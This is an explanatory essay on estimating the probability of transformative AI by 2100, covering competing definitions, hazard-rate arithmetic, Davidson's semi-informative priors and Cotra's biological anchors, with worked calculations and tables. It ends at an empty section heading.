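# Estimating the probability of transformative AI by 2100, and comparing it with nearer-term estimates

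## Fixing the question: what counts as transformative AI, and what "by 2100" means

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. Holden Karnofsky (2016) of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to pick out the AI that would matter most to the world, whether or not it resembled a human mind. Researchers have since estimated the probability of TAI by 2030, 2036, 2050 and 2100, using expert surveys, the history of other technologies and trends in computing power. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they are not all forecasting the same event.

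Near-term and long-term forecasts inform different decisions. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's best-known TAI forecast in 2020, told interviewer Daniel Filan that the organisation cared most about whether the probability of TAI within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent. If it was, funders could reasonably guess which institutions would build TAI and what designs they would use. If all the plausible dates had been 40 to 80 years away, slower investments, such as work with high-school students, would have looked better. The year 2036, which recurs throughout the literature, comes from Karnofsky's 2016 post, which gave TAI at least a 10% chance within 20 years.

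### Growth definitions and capability definitions

Karnofsky originally defined transformative AI loosely, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra, as she explained to Filan, defined it as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from just under 3% to about 32%, and a decade at that rate would multiply output by sixteen. The factor of ten is based on the Industrial Revolution, across which growth in world output rose from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to roughly 1% after 1850.

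This is a growth definition. It defines transformative AI by how fast the economy grows because of AI, without describing the AI itself. Cotra left out a description on purpose, to avoid arguments over whether the AI would be one program or many, or whether it could love. She conceded that the definition lacks concreteness as a result.

A capability definition concerns what AI can do. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) proposed one called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement": AI systems, singly or together, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky argued that a shortage of minds holds back innovation. If AI could come up with ideas, including ways to make more and better AI, the number of minds at work would no longer depend on human population growth. PASTA does not require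 AI that can replace people in all work, so AI that ran every stage of a research programme but could not teach a primary-school class would qualify. However, the definition does not specify how much science must speed up.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more familiar target, but almost everyone defines it differently. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) defines it as one or more computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks how individual researchers' predictions change, looked for wording those researchers share and settled on the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people.

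The most exact definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, and forecasters with strong records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026, which use a two-part definition. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same article gives a looser version, which replaces the 90th percentile with "top human performance" and drops the cost condition. The two-part definition is the better one to compare other forecasts with.

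LEAP's bar is lower than Davidson's in some respects and higher in others. A system may cost up to five times as much as a human and fail at a tenth of the tasks. But it must be on sale, so a model that a company keeps for its own use does not count. The panellists also forecast whether more than half of LEAP's panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which is not quite the same as whether it will exist.

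| Definition | What has to happen | Condition on cost | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI (Cotra, to Filan) | AI makes the world economy double in about 2.5 years instead of 25 | None | Growth |
| PASTA (Karnofsky) | AI can do essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology | None | Capability |
| AGI (Davidson) | Programs can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human | No more than a human | Capability |
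| AGI (FutureSearch) | AI can do most purely cognitive labour better and faster than people | Less than a human | Capability |
| AGI in LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | A system on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | At most five times a human | Capability |

Forecasters need to choose among these definitions before making any estimate, because even those who agree about the technology can give very different dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from the start of measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045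 may both be right. In surveys of AI researchers, changing only the question's wording has moved the median answer by 69 years.

How long the economy takes to respond is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI must take as long, since software spreads through the internet and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. With a lag of even ten years, AI that met a capability definition by 2035 would not meet a growth definition by then. The lag matters far less for a forecast to 2100, because AGI in 2050 would leave the economy half a century to catch up. A forecaster's capability and growth probabilities should therefore be closer together for 2100 than for 2035, unless that forecaster expects that growth of 30% a year will never come.

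Whether TAI is easier or harder to reach than AGI also depends on the definition. Karnofsky's more detailed definition requires AI that can do, at about human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages. Nearly any AGI would meet this definition, and some narrower systems might too, so it makes TAI at least as probable as AGI by any given date. Under Cotra's definition, which requires tenfold faster economic growth, TAI can be less probable than AGI, because AGI might exist for years while the world economy grows at 5%.

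Cotra defines TAI by its effect on growth, but she dated it by the year in which someone could afford the computing power to produce a single model that would cause that growth if copied and used everywhere. Her probabilities are therefore closer to capability forecasts than the word "transformative" suggests. For 2100, the most useful target is the broad one, AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's, with tenfold growth as its strict reading. Forecasts of AGI are evidence about this target, though they predict a different event.

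### Cumulative probability and hazard rate

The cumulative probability of an event "by 2100" is the chance that it happens at any time up to the end of that year. This probability can only stay level or rise for later dates. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance that *n* years pass without the event is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so the cumulative probability is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

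Take a hazard rate of 2%. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2035 is nine years, and 1 − 0.98⁹ is about 17%. To the end of 2100 is 74 years, and 1 − 0.98⁷⁴ is about 78%. One steady belief about each single year thus yields a figure that sounds cautious for 2035 and a figure that sounds bold for 2100. (LEAP's "before 2100" is a year shorter, which at this rate changes the answer by less than half a percentage point.)

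The hazard rate need not be constant, and much of the disagreement about 2100 is over how it will change. Suppose it is 4% a year for nine years, while investment surges, and 1% a year after that. The cumulative probability is then 31% by 2035 and 64% by 2100. Someone with this view gives TAI a higher probability by 2035, but a lower one by 2100, than someone who assumes a steady 2% a year. A 2100 estimate therefore can't be derived from a 2035 estimate without assuming how the rate changes afterwards.

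### What a reasonable range is

These probabilities are judgments, not measured frequencies. Davidson writes that his "represent reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". Several inputs to his method are themselves judgments, such as how hard AGI should have seemed before anyone had tried to build it. Plausible inputs at the low end give a 5% chance of AGI by 2100, and those at the high end give 35%.

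A reasonable range here is the span of answers that defensible inputs yield. A range of "5% to 35%" means that someone who accepts the most pessimistic inputs Davidson found plausible should say 5%, and that anyone who wants to say 60% has to dispute his inputs or bring in evidence that his method leaves out. It does not mean that the true probability very likely lies between those numbers. Davidson at one point calls the spread in his results a "confidence interval", but it is not one in the statistical sense. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and nobody can draw repeated samples of the history of AI. Someone making a decision still needs a single number, and gets it by weighting the inputs.

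### Compute and present methods

For forecasting, "present methods" means large neural networks that learn by gradient descent from data and environments, and their close descendants. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a network that learns to tell dogs from cats. It receives a million labelled photographs, and after each one gradient descent nudges the numbers in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. An environment is a simulated or real setting in which a model practises a task and gets a score, as when a program plays chess against itself. Learning in either way is called training, and it takes an enormous amount of arithmetic because it requires an enormous number of tries.

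Training compute is the total number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, that computers perform to train a model. It is a quantity, not a speed. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second needs about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ of them, and a thousand such machines need about twelve days. *AI in 2030*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, treats growth in compute as the key to AI progress, with better algorithms and data also important. Compute is also useful to forecasters because, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to Cotra's report, it is a concrete measure that can stand in for the much vaguer question of when TAI will arrive.

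The stand-in can be wrong in either direction, as Cotra told Filan. Someone might reach TAI more cheaply, for instance by using many specialised systems instead of one general model. Or the compute might become affordable before suitable data and environments are available.

### The question in December 2026

AI capabilities have advanced quickly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. In December 2025 it estimated a leading model's time horizon at nearly five hours, according to Sarma and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on a stricter version, which requires success 80% of the time, the best result as of April 20, 2026 was an hour and a half. Less than three weeks later, METR added a preview of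 Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert in LEAP's survey that spring expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. But the world economy is growing far more slowly than 32% a year. TAI in the next decade is a serious possibility, though not assured.

The estimate for 2100 therefore depends largely on how likely TAI is to arrive later if it has not arrived by 2035. The probability by 2100 equals the probability by 2035, plus the probability that TAI has not arrived by 2035 multiplied by the chance that it then arrives in the following 65 years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability by 2035 is 50%. Raising the chance of later arrival from 20% to 80% would then raise the total for 2100 from 60% to 90%. Arguments about the exact pace of the next few years do little to settle which total is more accurate.

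The chance of TAI later in the century depends more on why progress during the decade fell short of expectations. If AI had become highly capable and the economy was merely slow to adopt it, TAI under the growth definition could follow within years. If a war or treaty had stopped the supply of chips, the later chance would depend on how long the stoppage lasted. If present methods had reached their limits, it would depend on approaches not derived from them.

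A forecaster can start with a base rate for 2100, the probability they would assign knowing only how long and how hard people have tried to build transformative AI. They can then project computing power to estimate when training a transformative model will become affordable, assuming nothing slows or halts the growth in compute. The forecaster then has to lower the probability to account for shortages of data and training environments and for a slow economic response, and raise it to account for other routes to transformative AI, which have far more time to succeed by 2100 than by 2035. Surveys and forecasting tournaments provide an outside check before the forecaster combines these estimates into a range.

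## Starting from a base rate that ignores the state of the technology

Davidson asked what probability of AGI someone could reasonably hold in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI as a research field. Once a year, this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI yet, but they never see demonstrations, test scores or expert opinions. Davidson's central answers were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

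He set aside so much evidence to find a starting probability, which matters because TAI this century is a startling claim. Karnofsky analysed the common reaction that such forecasts are too wild to believe, and thought it usually rests on a simple comparison that makes the claim look improbable. For example, almost no startups become anything like Google, so a founder who expects to build the next Google starts with a low probability and has to show what makes this company different.

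The least favourable comparison for TAI comes from counting centuries. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, it will span tens of millions of centuries, so the chance that this one is the most important looks smaller than one in ten million. Karnofsky replied that the present is already unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined. Also, anyone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of launching a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within 10,000 years should give an average century in that period about a one in a thousand chance of being when the launch happens.

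He gave less weight to two other reasons for starting with a low probability. The first is AI's reputation for repeated hype, but the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and the boom of the early 1980s was more about commercial software for narrow purposes than about human-level AI. The second is that economic growth has held at a few percent a year for two centuries, which made him especially sceptical of TAI by 2036. But growth has mostly accelerated over the longer run of history.

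All of these comparisons are indirect. Counting centuries is relevant to how important TAI would be, but only loosely to when it will arrive. Davidson's method is a better starting point because it counts attempts to build TAI itself.

### Laplace's rule and why it misleads here

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed a fixed but unknown daily chance *p*, and initially treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each sunrise shifts belief towards higher values, and after *N* of them the probability of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This equals the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

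For AGI, each year of research counts as a trial. By the end of 2020, researchers had failed 64 times. Adding the two imaginary trials gives one success in 66, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. Combining the yearly chances gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 55% chance by 2100.

Davidson thought these figures were much too high because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any research had taken place, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Very few ambitious research projects succeed that fast. The founders' optimism is some reason to start with a high figure, but not one that high. Too much optimism at the start also makes the later forecasts too high.

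The answer also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI within the first decade falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

Laplace's rule does even worse once a forecaster allows that AGI might be impossible. A forecaster who starts with 80% confidence in the rule and 20% in impossibility should be 94% sure by 2020 that AGI is impossible, because the rule gave only one chance in 65 of seeing no AGI by then. That forecaster should give AGI about a 1% chance by 2036. Above a certain point, a higher first-year chance lowers the later forecast. Someone who began with a first-year chance of 1/100 instead of the rule's 1/2 would be only 29% sure in 2020 that AGI is impossible, and would give it about a 6% chance by 2036.

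### The four inputs

Davidson kept the repeated trials from Laplace's rule but made four of its unjustified assumptions adjustable. He called the result a semi-informative prior, a starting probability based on common sense and historical comparisons but not on how AI works.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial succeeds. Write it as 1/*K*. Another input, the number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how fast failure erodes that initial belief. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

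1/(*K* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *K* is 2 and *v* is 1. To choose *v*, Davidson considered what a reasonable person would conclude from failure. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century passes without success. If *v* is 0.1, the yearly chance falls to 1/1100, which is too large a drop because a century of failure was never very surprising. If *v* is 10, it barely changes, to 1/110, and if *v* is 1, it halves to 1/200. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly used 1. The choice hardly affects the probability for 2036 but matters more for 2100. If *K* is 100, changing *v* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the 2100 figure from 33% to 23%.

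The start date matters because only failures after it count as evidence. Davidson mostly used 1956, but also tried 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy computing power comparable to the human brain's. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, the count could start then, with early years given less weight because ancient societies made very little technical progress in a year. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 amounted to only 139 to 220 modern ones. Adding that many failures lowers the 2100 figure for *K* = 300 from 18% to between 12% and 14%. Counting each of those years as a full trial would lower it much further.

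The last input is the definition of a trial, which can be a year or a given percentage increase in research effort or computing power.

In practice, the first-trial probability is a way of stating the chance of success over a longer period, though some readers have objected that it means nothing because nobody can point to a "first trial" of building AGI. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/*K* means even odds of success within the first *K* − 1 years. Davidson set it by asking how likely success should have seemed over the first 50 or 100 years of trying, which also removes the dependence on whether trials are months or years.

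### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Since no one has built AGI before, Davidson looked at four classes of events that resemble it in some respect.

He thought the most relevant reference class was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. After adjusting for the failures the list leaves out, he took 1/300 as a conservative estimate of the first-year chance of success, which implies a 25% chance within a century of effort. An optimistic reading gave 1/50, and he thought anything below 1/3000 was hard to defend.

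Two of the classes set upper limits. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies, and Davidson expected an average of less than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. Giving every such project a high chance would predict far more arrivals than that, so he capped the figure at about 1/100. He also assumed that history contains two developments that transformed work and society as AGI might. Spreading these over history in proportion to technological progress gives a cap of 1/130.

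Finally, each year mathematicians have resolved about one in 170 of the notable conjectures that were still open. This reference class has the best data but resembles AGI the least.

Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and said that reasonable estimates could differ from his by a factor of three or more. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

### The calculation for 2036 and 2100

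With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial fails after *n* failures is (*K* + *n* − 1)/(*K* + *n*). To find the chance that the next *m* trials all fail, multiply *m* such fractions together. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving (*K* + *n* − 1)/(*K* + *n* + *m* − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

*m*/(*K* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Counting from the end of 2020, *n* is 64, and *m* is 16 for 2036 or 80 for 2100. With *K* at 300, the chance by 2100 is 80/(300 + 64 + 80 − 1) = 80/443, or 18%. Counting from the end of 2026, *n* is 70, and *m* is 10 for 2036 or 74 for 2100.

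| First-trial probability | By 2036, seen from end of 2020 | By 2100, seen from end of 2020 | By 2036, seen from end of 2026 | By 2100, seen from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 55% | 12% | 51% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 33% | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 18% | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 7.0% | 0.9% | 6.5% |

Six more years without AGI cut the 2036 figures by more than a third but barely change those for 2100. This is mainly because the time left until 2036 has shrunk from 16 years to 10, while the time left until 2100 has shrunk only from 80 to 74. The failures themselves are weak evidence. If *K* is 300, they lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/364 to 1/370.

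Decades of failed attempts to build AGI are therefore a poor argument for a very low forecast. A forecaster who estimates a 1% chance of AGI by 2036 does so almost entirely because they assumed it would be extremely hard before anyone had tried.

### Counting researchers and computing power instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of effort that AGI requires. Under this definition, an extra thousand researcher-years in 1960 counts as many more trials than the same amount today.

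To carry over the first-trial probability, he assumed it described a field growing at a typical rate, which he took to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year. That is about two and a half times as many 1% increases each year as in a typical field, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half typical years. The 64 years to 2020 become about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 about 40. With *K* still at 300, the formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, double the calendar-year figure.

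Defining a trial as a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run to date gives a similar result, but the calculation takes more steps. To compare compute with research, Davidson used an OpenAI analysis which found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. Researcher-years had roughly doubled over the same period, so one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of compute.

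Between 1956 and 2020, the price of computation fell by a factor of 10¹¹, while spending on the largest training run rose from a notional $1 to the $4.6 million that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was thought to have cost. By this conversion, those 64 years count as about 193 typical years. Davidson expected prices to fall another hundredfold by 2036. His method then gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest run costs $100 million by that year, and about 13% if it costs $100 billion. He averaged these results with the higher figures from three models based on quantities from biology and reached 15%.

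Fast-growing inputs raise Davidson's near-term estimate more than his long-term one, because he assumed that growth in the number of AI researchers would slow from 11% a year to about 4% after 2036, and that spending on the largest training run would stay flat from then on. His central estimate for 2036, which combines all three kinds of trial, is nearly twice the 4.2% that comes from counting calendar years alone. For 2100, it is 20%, only slightly above the 18% from counting years.

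### Davidson's results

Davidson combined the three definitions by giving each an initial weight, along with some weight on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020. Karnofsky also reports the results for 2060.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (one year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
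| Start of the count | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% later | 20% on 1956, 80% later |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2060 | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

A shorter explanation of the method, Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), gives probabilities of about 6% before 2030 and 11% before 2050 for the central case. It mistakenly gives the central first-trial probability as 4%. That input is 1/300, and 4% is the calendar-year result for 2036.

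The low and high columns are fairly extreme, because each combines several cautious or several bold assumptions.

### Objections from reviewers

Open Philanthropy had academics review the report and published their comments with Davidson's replies. The economist Robin Hanson opened *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their assumptions up front with papers whose readers have to dig for them. In Davidson's report, the main assumption that readers have to find is the value of *K*. Readers who accept 1/300 will end up near his central figures whatever they think of the other inputs, and they have little reason to accept the rest if they reject that value.

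Another criticism is that research is not a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, and AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson discussed this at length with the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, and answered with a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own trials. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%, so probability shifted from the early years to later ones. His estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred.

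That reply works only because the model doesn't account for how many achievements are still missing. Suppose a forecaster knows that three independent achievements remain and applies Laplace's generous rule to each. The chance of completing all three by 2036 is then 0.8%, compared with 20% for one. By 2100, the chance of completing all three is about 17%. A forecaster who believes several hard problems remain can therefore nearly rule out AGI within 16 years and still consider it quite possible within 80.

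Another reviewer disliked using a single probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both say 50%, but they are not equally confident, and the difference can matter for decisions. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted forecasts and choose the action that minimises the worst regret. Davidson replied that he had wanted to do the simplest analysis first, and gave an example of how the two approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose that investing in AI safety yields 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing yields 1 either way. Of five equally credible forecasts, one says near and four say far. Someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest, because investing yields an average of 3/5, which is less than 1. Someone who minimises the worst regret invests, because wrongly declining loses 2 and wrongly investing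 loses only 1.

The same reviewer doubted that any list of inputs could be complete. A government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from reaching AGI first, and either event would change the chance of success. Davidson accepted that the report probably leaves out considerations nobody had thought of, and called its results one perspective among several. These omissions matter more for the 2100 estimate than for the 2036 one, because such events have much more time to occur.

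Davidson thought the same method would not predict the philosopher's stone, because the inputs would differ. Alchemists failed for centuries, no serious field is now working on the problem, and there is less reason to think it can be solved. The human brain, by contrast, shows that general intelligence is physically possible.

### Using the base rate in 2026

The first adjustment is for the years that have passed without AGI. Davidson calculated that if no one had built AGI by 2025, his central figure for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Those numbers imply that he gave AGI about a 3.6% chance of arriving by 2025. Applying the same adjustment to his 20% for 2100 gives (0.20 − 0.036)/(1 − 0.036), or 17%, which matches the calendar-year calculation for *K* = 300. So 17% is a fair central base rate for 2100 as of December 2026, with about 5% for less optimistic inputs and about 30% for more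 optimistic ones.

The next step is to adjust the base rate for evidence the isolated forecaster lacked. In 2021 Davidson expected the state of AI to lower his near-term figures, because the best systems were nowhere near able to run a company or conduct scientific research. He thought expert surveys and compute-based models would raise the estimates, and that economic history could raise or lower them. The gap between AI and human professionals is now much smaller, and leading models complete software tasks that take skilled people hours. The state of AI therefore no longer justifies a large reduction in the probability for the 2030s, and it is a reason to raise the probability for 2100.

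How far to raise the base rate depends on how surprising today's AI would be if AGI were more than 74 years away. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the prior odds by the ratio of the chance of seeing this evidence if AGI arrives by 2100 to the chance of seeing it if AGI doesn't. Suppose half of the possible histories with AGI by 2100 would contain systems like today's by 2026, but only a tenth of those without it would. The ratio is then five, which raises the probability from 17% to 51%. A ratio of two would raise it to 29%, and a ratio of twenty to 80%. I would be surprised by a ratio near one, because the base rate is low on account of the possibility that AGI takes many centuries of effort, and I wouldn't expect seventy years of work on a problem that hard to have produced so much.

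Karnofsky put the probability of TAI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, and judged Davidson's figures to be lower than his own but not much lower. That is right for 2036, but the gap for 2100 is large. Moving from 20% to two-thirds raises the odds from one to four to two to one, which takes evidence eight times likelier if TAI is coming this century than if it is not. Good evidence can be that strong, but it has to come from outside the base rate. A forecaster should also count it only once. Rapid growth in compute, for example, already raises the figures that use compute as a trial, so it is not a separate reason to raise them again.

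The base rate works better as a floor on the probability by 2100 than on the probability within the next decade. Even someone who distrusts every claim about AI progress has to justify a figure below about 6% by 2100. They must either hold that AGI looked like a task for more than a thousand years of effort, or offer specific evidence that it is impossible or that something will prevent it. The floor assumes that research continues, because only years with research count as trials. If research stopped for 30 of the next 74 years, the figure for *K* = 300 would fall from 17% to 11%. The floor applies to AGI, whereas TAI under the growth definition also requires an economic response.

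The base rate does not depend on present methods succeeding, so it can also be used to estimate the chance that AGI arrives later if they fail. If no one has built AGI by the end of 2035, researchers will have failed in 79 yearly trials and will have 65 left. The chance of success by 2100 is then 27% if *K* is 100, 15% if *K* is 300 and 6% if *K* is 1000. These estimates are cautious because they do not take into account what AI can already do.

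## Estimating how much computing power is needed and when it becomes affordable

The biological anchors model uses some knowledge of how AI works, which Davidson's isolated forecaster lacks. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would have taken to train a single transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, then projected when a project could first afford to train one.

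Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra had no earlier cases to extrapolate from. She used the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, as her reference point. There are several ways to count the computation that went into producing a brain, and the estimates range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build TAI, so Epoch AI describes the date when this becomes affordable as a soft upper bound. On this view, TAI is likely by then because even an expensive route would be affordable, though a cheaper one may come first. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of it. He found this forecast more informative than any other, but saw its complexity and many uncertain assumptions as weaknesses.

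Cotra released the report as a draft, and its structure has held up better than its numbers. She warned in the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that she had worked mostly on the structure and that the numbers were still in flux.

### The six anchors

Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what the AI company DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. The lifetime anchor multiplies the 10²⁴ figure by about 1000 because machines learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text.

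The evolution anchor adds up the computation performed by every animal brain since neurons appeared, roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

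The other four anchors start from the size of the model. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times as many as the brain. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Three of the four anchors are based on an ordinary neural network, which at that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The genome anchor uses only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome, because evolution searched over compact genomes rather than every possible brain.

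For these four anchors, the training compute is

*F* × *H* × *K P*^*α*,

where *F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and *P* is the number of parameters. The effective horizon length is how long the model must act before one useful piece of feedback arrives. The last term, *K P*^*α*, is the number of pieces of feedback that training requires.

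Cotra illustrated the formula with a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that it would need about 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, somewhat less than a mouse's brain, and that an hour of play would yield one piece of feedback. With *K* at 1700 and *α* at 0.8, training takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ hours of play. Each hour requires 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. Cotra thought this cost explained why nobody had built such a model.

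The table gives Cotra's median for each anchor, first with 2020 algorithms and then with the best algorithms she expected by 2100. Each weight is her probability that the anchor describes the minimum compute needed.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Median FLOP, 2100 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 5% |
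| Short horizon | Neural network, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after about 5 years | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Neural network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 10³⁴ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁶ | 10% |
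| None of these | More compute than any anchor predicts | – | – | 10% |

Each anchor covers a wide range of values around its median. The low ends of some ranges fell below what companies could already afford in 2020, and Cotra reasoned that if so little compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would have used it by then. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, roughly AlphaStar's total, and lowered the probability of values up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

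### How long a model must wait for feedback

The effective horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and she found anything from one subjective second to several years plausible. When a language model predicts the next word, the prediction can be checked almost immediately. But if a model has to work on a research problem for a year before anyone can judge the result, each piece of training feedback requires a year of computation.

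Cotra thought a long horizon might be necessary because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Gradient descent is far less efficient than people are. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, whereas professional players train for a few years. Cotra doubted that researchers could design an efficient learning method by hand. She expected them to use gradient descent to find a model with its own better way of learning, which is called meta-learning. Natural selection seems to have done this with animals, and it took about a generation to select the better learner of two animals.

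But researchers might avoid such long waits. People can reward a model for early steps that usually lead to good results, much as adults praise a child for doing homework. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. A match of the game Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program played well with a horizon of about two minutes because it was so good at fast combat that mediocre strategy was enough.

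Training might well mix short and long horizons, and the average horizon would then depend heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's calculations, the horizons range from one second to 32 years. If 80% of the examples have the shortest horizon, 80% of the rest have the next shortest, and so on, the average is 15 minutes. If each share is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years.

Cotra gave the most weight to the medium horizon because she expected these shortcuts to work in part. She treated the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default, with an 80% chance that the computing power it estimates, or less, would be enough. She gave the genome anchor only 10%, partly because it seems to underestimate the cost of meta-learning. If it were right, training a model to learn new games like a person would have cost only about $2 million, and several groups had already tried to build such a model.

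### The 10% held in reserve

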